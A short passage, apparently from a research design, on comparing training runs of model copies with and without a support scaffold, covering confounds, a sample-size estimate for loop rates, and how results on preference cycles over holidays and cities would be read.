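A copy with support may complete more tasks in training and so learn more from them in general, which could confound the comparison. The researcher should therefore also compare the copies at points in training where they solve equal shares of tasks without support. The researcher would need about 385 episodes per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between loop rates of 50% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level.

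If the copies differed in loops but not in cycles, the scaffold would have changed a working habit without any detectable effect on preferences. The results would be evidence that scaffolds can substitute for coherent preferences in training only if the unsupported copy showed fewer cycles among holidays than the original model, with no similar improvement on cities, and the supported copies did not show this gain.
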